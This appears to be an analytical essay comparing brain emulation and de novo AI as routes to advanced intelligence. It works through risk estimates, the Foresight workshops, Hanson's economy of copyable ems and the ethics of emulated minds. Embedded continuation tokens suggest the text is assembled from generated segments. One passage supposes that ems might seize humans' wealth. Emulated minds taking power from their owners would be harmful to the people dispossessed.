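Suppose the risk from building AI directly (a) is 20% and the risk from emulation itself (e) is 5%. Emulation is then the safer route only if the risk from the later transition to AI (b) is below about 16%, roughly a fifth lower than a. If emulations halved the later risk to 10%, the total would be 14.5%. But a campaign to speed up emulation might produce neuromorphic AI instead, with a risk of, say, 30%. The campaign would then need about a 65% chance of reaching emulation first to be worth starting.

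Eth thinks emulations could reduce the later risk from de novo AI enough to make emulation the safer route. Their makers could choose intelligent and ethical people to copy, and psychologists already know something about spotting antisocial tendencies. The brain tolerates small faults, so a minor mistake that would do harm in a de novo AI might be harmless in an emulation. The emulations could then work on AI safety faster than biological humans can. Eth accepts that commercial competition might favour profitable workers over ethical ones. He supports speeding up emulation only if doing so would not speed up neuromorphic AI as much.

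Anna Salamon presented a version of the argument about speed, from joint work with Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*. She imagines a project with a four-year lead over its rivals. If its emulations think 1,000 times faster than people, they have 4,000 years of thinking time in which to design a safe AI. Computers would also seem slower to them, which would make their experiments easier to follow. But *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that early emulations would run at no more than about five times human speed, which would give them at most about 20 years of thinking time. That would be useful, but each copy would cost 40 to 200 times as much as hiring a person for the same work.

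Sandberg agrees with part of Bostrom's case. In 2010 he thought emulation had an advantage in "docility/friendliness", which is close to Bostrom's concession that emulations would be more likely to have human-like motives. They differ more over timing. Bostrom emphasises using the time before superintelligence to work out how to control it, whereas Sandberg gives more weight to meeting the dangers while they are still small. Eckersley and Sandberg's conclusions cover the arrival of emulation but not the second transition, which is probably the strongest objection to using them to choose between the routes.

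Sandberg discussed AI danger more directly in March 2019, at an online workshop held by the Carboncopies Foundation. Wiley (2019) reports in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* that Sandberg worried that writings such as Bostrom's might slow AI research. Sandberg also warned that even if building human-level AI turned out to be better than not building it, a safe version might not be easier to build than a dangerous one. He thought the worst case was AI that works reasonably well until some turning point, after which the danger can no longer be avoided. He wanted any dangers to appear earlier, while AI was still manageable.

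### The attempt to change the order

As forecasts for human-level AI shortened, some researchers returned to the idea of speeding up emulation. The report on Foresight Institute's 2023 workshop sets out the plan and three conditions for it: AI must not be extremely close, a concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation significantly, and that effort must not create other risks or ethical problems.

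Sandberg also co-chaired a second workshop, in May 2024, which about 60 people attended. Rao (2024), in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, records rough estimates of $2 billion to $4 billion and ten years for a detailed human emulation. A "lo-fi" version, which a computer would learn from recordings of brain activity and behaviour, might cost $1 billion to $2 billion and take seven years, though the group that studied this approach allowed up to 20 years for a comprehensive human model.

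In his talk, Sandberg asked the field to treat its critics as an "unpaid focus group" and to develop clearer measures of success. He also joined a working group on a new roadmap. According to Rao's summary, that group's work could matter for AI safety because emulation might produce beings that are "aligned by default" and have superhuman abilities. This is the group's view rather than Sandberg's alone, and it goes further than his 2010 claim that emulation had an advantage.

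The conditions are hard to meet at the same time. AI's recent progress makes the faster lo-fi approach more attractive, but a model that learns to imitate a person may not have that person's values. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns that if researchers use machine learning to fill gaps in an emulation, it might behave like a human for 30 seconds and then gradually become something else. The workshop's group on detailed emulation also considered its own approach safer than lo-fi.

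### Would the research mostly help AI?

The essay's larger objection is that AI developers would be better placed than the emulation project to exploit the partial insights researchers would gain on the way to an emulation. It argues that solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem would therefore do harm, and only complete success would do good. It points to Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, where a neuroscientist says the aim is to discover the brain's "core algorithm".

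Secrecy might help, but a project of this size would have trouble keeping its methods from leaking. Researchers could also try to copy the brain without learning how it works. According to the essay, this probably isn't possible in practice, because they would need to build and test models of small parts along the way.

At the 2019 workshop, Sandberg and Randal Koene, the founder of Carboncopies, concluded instead that emulation research would not necessarily speed up AI and might help it very little. Wiley explains that emulation depends mainly on reproducing the low-level workings of neurons, whereas AI developers would benefit from knowing the algorithms those neurons carry out. Experts had already disagreed about emulation's value to AI. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* cites a survey that asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Emulation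 was among the answers of 46% of participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence, but of nobody in the group drawn from the 100 most cited AI authors.

Koene and Sandberg's argument is convincing for brain maps, which the essay describes as a possible exception to its objection, but it is weaker for learning. An emulation that can't form lasting memories may need no theory of how the brain learns, but by the essay's estimate it would be about as useful as a modern language model. A more useful emulation needs accurate rules for how neurons change with experience, and AI developers might well want those rules.

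The essay's fear that emulation research would speed up AI has little historical support so far. Its author concedes that AI does not seem to have taken much from neuroscience. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* very roughly estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring human-level AI forward by about a day. That average could include a small chance of a discovery with a much larger effect. But AI has advanced considerably without copying the brain, and each further advance leaves less for emulation research to add, so the danger of spillover is probably smaller than it looked in 2014.

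The possible benefit has shrunk for the same reason. According to the analysis, the best remaining case for emulation is a world where governments halt AI development near human level and keep the halt in place long enough for emulations to help. The estimated chance of a halt in a world where emulations would be useful is about 1%. Even then, spending $100 million beforehand would bring emulation forward by only an estimated nine days or so, because the AI available by then could redo most of the work.

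## Hanson's economy of emulated minds and Sandberg's response

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) works out what would happen to an economy whose workers were "ems", emulated human minds that run on computers and that employers could copy. His scenario needs ems to arrive well before human-level de novo AI. That now looks unlikely, but Sandberg thinks the central economic argument holds for copyable workers whether they are ems or AIs.

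### How copying changes wages and growth

An employer who wants a thousand excellent programmers today has to find them one by one. With ems, the employer needs to find only one and copy it, because every copy starts with the original's skills and memories. The supply of computers is then the only limit on the supply of good programmers.

A single em could keep its price high by refusing to let anyone make many copies, but competition between different people's ems would remove that power. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once ems of 1,000 people compete for jobs and developers have found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. A commenter on Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, apparently Hanson, guesses that wages would typically be 10% above that cost.

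Suppose, using invented numbers, that an em costs $10,000 a year to run at human speed, and Ana's em writes ten programs a year, worth $10,000 each. While it has no competitors, it can charge nearly $100,000 a year. Then Ben's em, which is just as good, offers to work for $60,000, and Ana's em goes lower. Because both can make unlimited copies of themselves, the bidding continues until the price is about $11,000 a year, or $1,100 per program, just above the running cost.

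Carl's em writes only eight programs a year. At $1,100 each, they would bring in $8,800, which doesn't cover the em's hardware, so nobody runs it. Running it faster wouldn't help, because hardware costs rise roughly in proportion to speed. A small difference in ability can therefore determine whether an employer makes a million copies of someone or none. Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", each made up of all the copies of one original.

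These workers would have almost nothing to spare and might work 12 hours of each subjective day, though in virtual reality they need not suffer hunger or illness. Biological humans could no longer earn wages, but they would own most of the economy at the start and could live on their investments.

The economy would grow quickly because factories could produce workers as fast as they produce other machines. Hanson points to 3D printers that make about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could copy itself in about five weeks. Earlier jumps in growth, from foraging to farming and from farming to industry, suggest a doubling time of a week to a month for the next era. He settles on a month, which would multiply output about 4,000 times in a year. He expects the whole era to last only a year or two, though ems running at 1,000 times human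 speed would experience it as millennia.

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib, calls this growth rate Hanson's "single craziest claim". He argues that zoning rules, scarce materials and any essential job that ems do badly would slow the economy down. Hanson replies that a sceptic could have said the same before farming or industry. Caplan answers in a second Econlib post that monthly doubling would mean overcoming obstacles at an ever faster rate.

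Caplan is right that one slow input can hold back the rest. If the electricity supply could double only once a year, the number of ems could not double much faster for long. But yearly doubling would still be about fifteen times as fast as the economy doubles today. Caplan puts the chance of monthly doubling at one in a million, even if ems exist. That seems far too confident, and the em economy would be a radical change even if it grew much more slowly.

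### Sandberg's review

In his *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Sandberg predicts that the book will become a classic, partly because it contains so much to disagree with. He is most interested in its method. Futurists usually write several scenarios to cover a range of possible outcomes. Hanson builds only one, choosing the most likely option at each point, or the simplest when none stands out, and making the parts fit together. Sandberg thinks this makes readers consider the future as a practical matter rather than as the usual vague utopia or dystopia.

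The detail can also mislead, because each added detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to be true. People who overlook this commit the conjunction fallacy. A scenario with 31 independent details, each 80% likely, has less than one chance in a thousand of being entirely right.

Hanson accepts the point. He puts the chance of his exact scenario at "much less than one in a thousand", but expects his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and in at least 10% overall. If de novo AI comes first, the 10% figure depends mostly on how much of the analysis also applies to AI.

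Sandberg's main complaint is that Hanson does too little to show that emulation is possible. Many readers find the idea incredible, and the book risks looking like what the philosopher Alfred Nordmann called "if-then ethics", in which an author assumes something outrageous and works out the consequences. Sandberg thinks Hanson could have made fairly strong arguments that emulation is feasible.

He also proposes testing the scenario by looking for the smallest changes to its assumptions that would radically change the outcome, such as making lives precious or change slow. He leaves the test to others, but the wage example suggests one candidate. If a law limited each original to 1,000 copies, 1,000 originals would supply only a million workers. Employers would have to compete for them, and each worker would be harder to replace. Hanson concedes that strong global coordination could restrict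 copying in this way, but it would require intrusive surveillance, and a country that refused to join could undercut everyone else.

Sandberg thinks the em scenario is worth studying because it is easier to predict than a world of de novo AI. An em has a human mind, so neuroscience and economics limit what it might do, whereas an engineered mind could be almost anything. He compares the scenario to a small gap in the mist covering the future.

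The growth argument depends much less on what the minds are like. Sandberg calls copyable human or machine capital "economic plutonium" because its owners can turn capital almost directly into labour. The wage example would work just as well if Ana's em were a trained AI model. But Hanson's predictions about marriage, religion and clan loyalty hold only if the workers want roughly what people want.

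### An economy with nobody to enjoy it

Sandberg also worries that the em era could quickly turn into something worse. He draws on the blogger Scott Alexander, who argues in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) that employers would alter em minds. They could give ems the equivalent of permanent stimulants, or control the parts of the brain that produce pleasure, until the ems could think only about work.

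Alexander then imagines a battery company that replaces its workers, its inventor and its chief executive with software. Automated funds buy its shares, and its batteries are used only in trucks that carry materials to other automated companies. Every step makes the company more efficient, but it ends up serving nobody. In Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?*, he doubts that a whole economy would end up this way, because companies begin by selling to people, or to other companies that do, and people ultimately own them. A closed loop would have to form by accident, or through a long chain of companies that each serve the next one slightly badly.

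Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes how competition could eliminate consciousness without any accident. An emulation that buys its arithmetic from a specialised module can work more cheaply than one that does its own. The same may be true of language, and eventually of decisions about its own life. Emulations that keep their whole minds would lose business to those that don't. If the modules are not conscious, the result could be an enormously wealthy society with no conscious beings to benefit from it. Bostrom also describes a future in which the workers stay conscious but do only repetitive work.

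Bostrom doubts that music and humour would survive as ways to show off ability, much as a peacock's tail shows that the bird is healthy. He thinks auditors could inspect a mind directly and certify its abilities with fewer resources. He argues that nobody has good grounds for ruling out either future, though he doesn't predict either one. If competition does lead that way, he argues, the only remedy is a single world authority that controls which kinds of mind can multiply.

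In *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson objects that Alexander sees no humanity or moral value in people who are absorbed in their work. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of endless work, since many people who live for their jobs have good lives, but it doesn't address the fear of a world without consciousness. On that second fear, Hanson expects the brain's complexity to prevent designers from removing any major human ability, though they might weaken the desire for art, sex or children. That protection might not last long if researchers could test changes on thousands of copies and restore any copies they damaged.

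Sandberg thinks nobody yet has good tools for analysing such futures, and that economists may not be able to say much about them because they mostly study the existing economy. The worry seems at least as serious for de novo AI, because ems would start with human desires, whereas an economy of engineered workers might never contain anyone who enjoys anything.

### Whether ems count as people

Caplan objects that Hanson claims to avoid the philosophy of mind but assumes that ems are "just as human as you or me". Hanson calls ems the reader's descendants and writes very little about the biological humans alive at the time. Hanson replies that these complaints are about language and emphasis. He says that constantly calling ems "machines that act like humans" would make the book unreadable, and that very little happens to biological humans in so short an era. Caplan finds this last claim bizarre,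 because on Hanson's account those humans become fabulously rich almost overnight.

The disagreement hardly affects the wage forecast, since an employer pays for what an em does whether or not it feels anything, but it matters a great deal for judging the outcome. Hanson thinks the em world does well partly because so many creatures in it would find their lives worth living. If ems feel nothing, the only benefit left is the wealth of biological humans, for as long as the ems let them keep it. Caplan calculates that if each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing that wealth, the risk over one human year would be about 40%, assuming roughly 100 generations a year. Hanson says he offered only "a reasonable hope" that humans would be safe.

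If ems do have feelings, their owners could torture them to make them work. Hanson doubts this would be common, because threats of pain seem useful mainly for routine physical labour, and slavery brings little profit when free workers cost almost nothing beyond their hardware. Caplan replies that Stalin's nuclear scientists did complex work quickly in fear of death. He adds that owners would know how productive each copy could be, so they could set demanding targets without punishing workers who could never have met them.

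Hanson's point about profit is probably his better one, but it is weaker than it looks. In the invented example, enslaving Ana's em would save its employer at most $1,000 of an $11,000 wage. In a market as competitive as the one Hanson describes, a 9% saving could determine which companies survive.

### What people would owe to emulations

Sandberg considered the treatment of emulated minds in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), two years before Hanson's book appeared, so the paper is not a reply to Hanson. But Sandberg did already mention early work on the economics of emulation. According to *Can software suffer?* (2014), he thought this work suggested that emulations could be "a massively disruptive force".

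Because nobody can yet prove whether software suffers, Sandberg proposes a principle of analogy, under which people should assume that an emulation has the same mental properties as the original unless there is evidence against it. Pinching an emulated mouse's tail would then be as wrong as pinching a real mouse's, though researchers could avoid the problem by leaving out the pain signals. In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, Sandberg says that electrical activity nothing like the real animal's would be evidence against suffering in the emulation.

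By this standard, Hanson's workers would have strong moral claims. Most of them are "spurs", copies that start work in the morning and retire or end the same day. A spur never needs a night's sleep or a holiday, which helps cut costs by a factor of two or three. Hanson expects ems to regard the end of a spur as part of their lives they choose not to remember.

Sandberg's account of death gives this view some support. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he says death is bad because it may involve suffering and permanently ends a person's experience and identity. An emulation restored from a backup loses only its latest memories, so he speaks of "partial deaths" that don't seem as bad. But the losses could add up. An em that made 1,000 one-day spurs every day and ended them all would discard 1,000 years of experience a year. The ems' acceptance of this is weak evidence that it's harmless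 because, as Alexander points out, the economy can be made up only of copies of the 1% of people who don't mind.

Copying would also create legal problems. Sandberg asks whether a contract binds every copy of the person who signed it, and how to stop people from winning elections by copying themselves. Hanson suggests weighting votes by speed, so that a thousand copies at normal speed count the same as one running a thousand times faster. Since speed costs money, political power would then depend on spending on hardware.

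Sandberg's hardest case may be the damaged emulations that early scans could produce. In a passage quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, he argues that if it would be wrong to let a human in the same condition die, it would be wrong to switch off the emulation. The world might then have to support many "patients" with no realistic chance of a cure. In the invented economy, each worker has $1,000 a year to spare, so running one patient at human speed would take all the spare income of ten workers.

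Running the patient at a thousandth of that speed, as Hanson imagines for some retired ems, would cost about $10 a year. But the patient would experience less than nine hours a year and could hardly talk with anyone outside. According to io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Sandberg had already asked in a 2013 talk whether emulations have a right to live in real time.

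Even a healthy emulation would depend on whoever controls its computer. Sandberg warns that anyone with access could erase it, alter it or secretly copy it. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, argues that this vulnerability doesn't make it wrong to create emulations, provided that institutions can stop people from exploiting their power. He prefers competing institutions to a central one, presumably because an emulation could then leave a host that mistreated it. In Hanson's economy, though, an em with $1,000 a year to spare might not be able to afford the move. Bostrom wants a central authority because he fears what competition would do to emulated minds.
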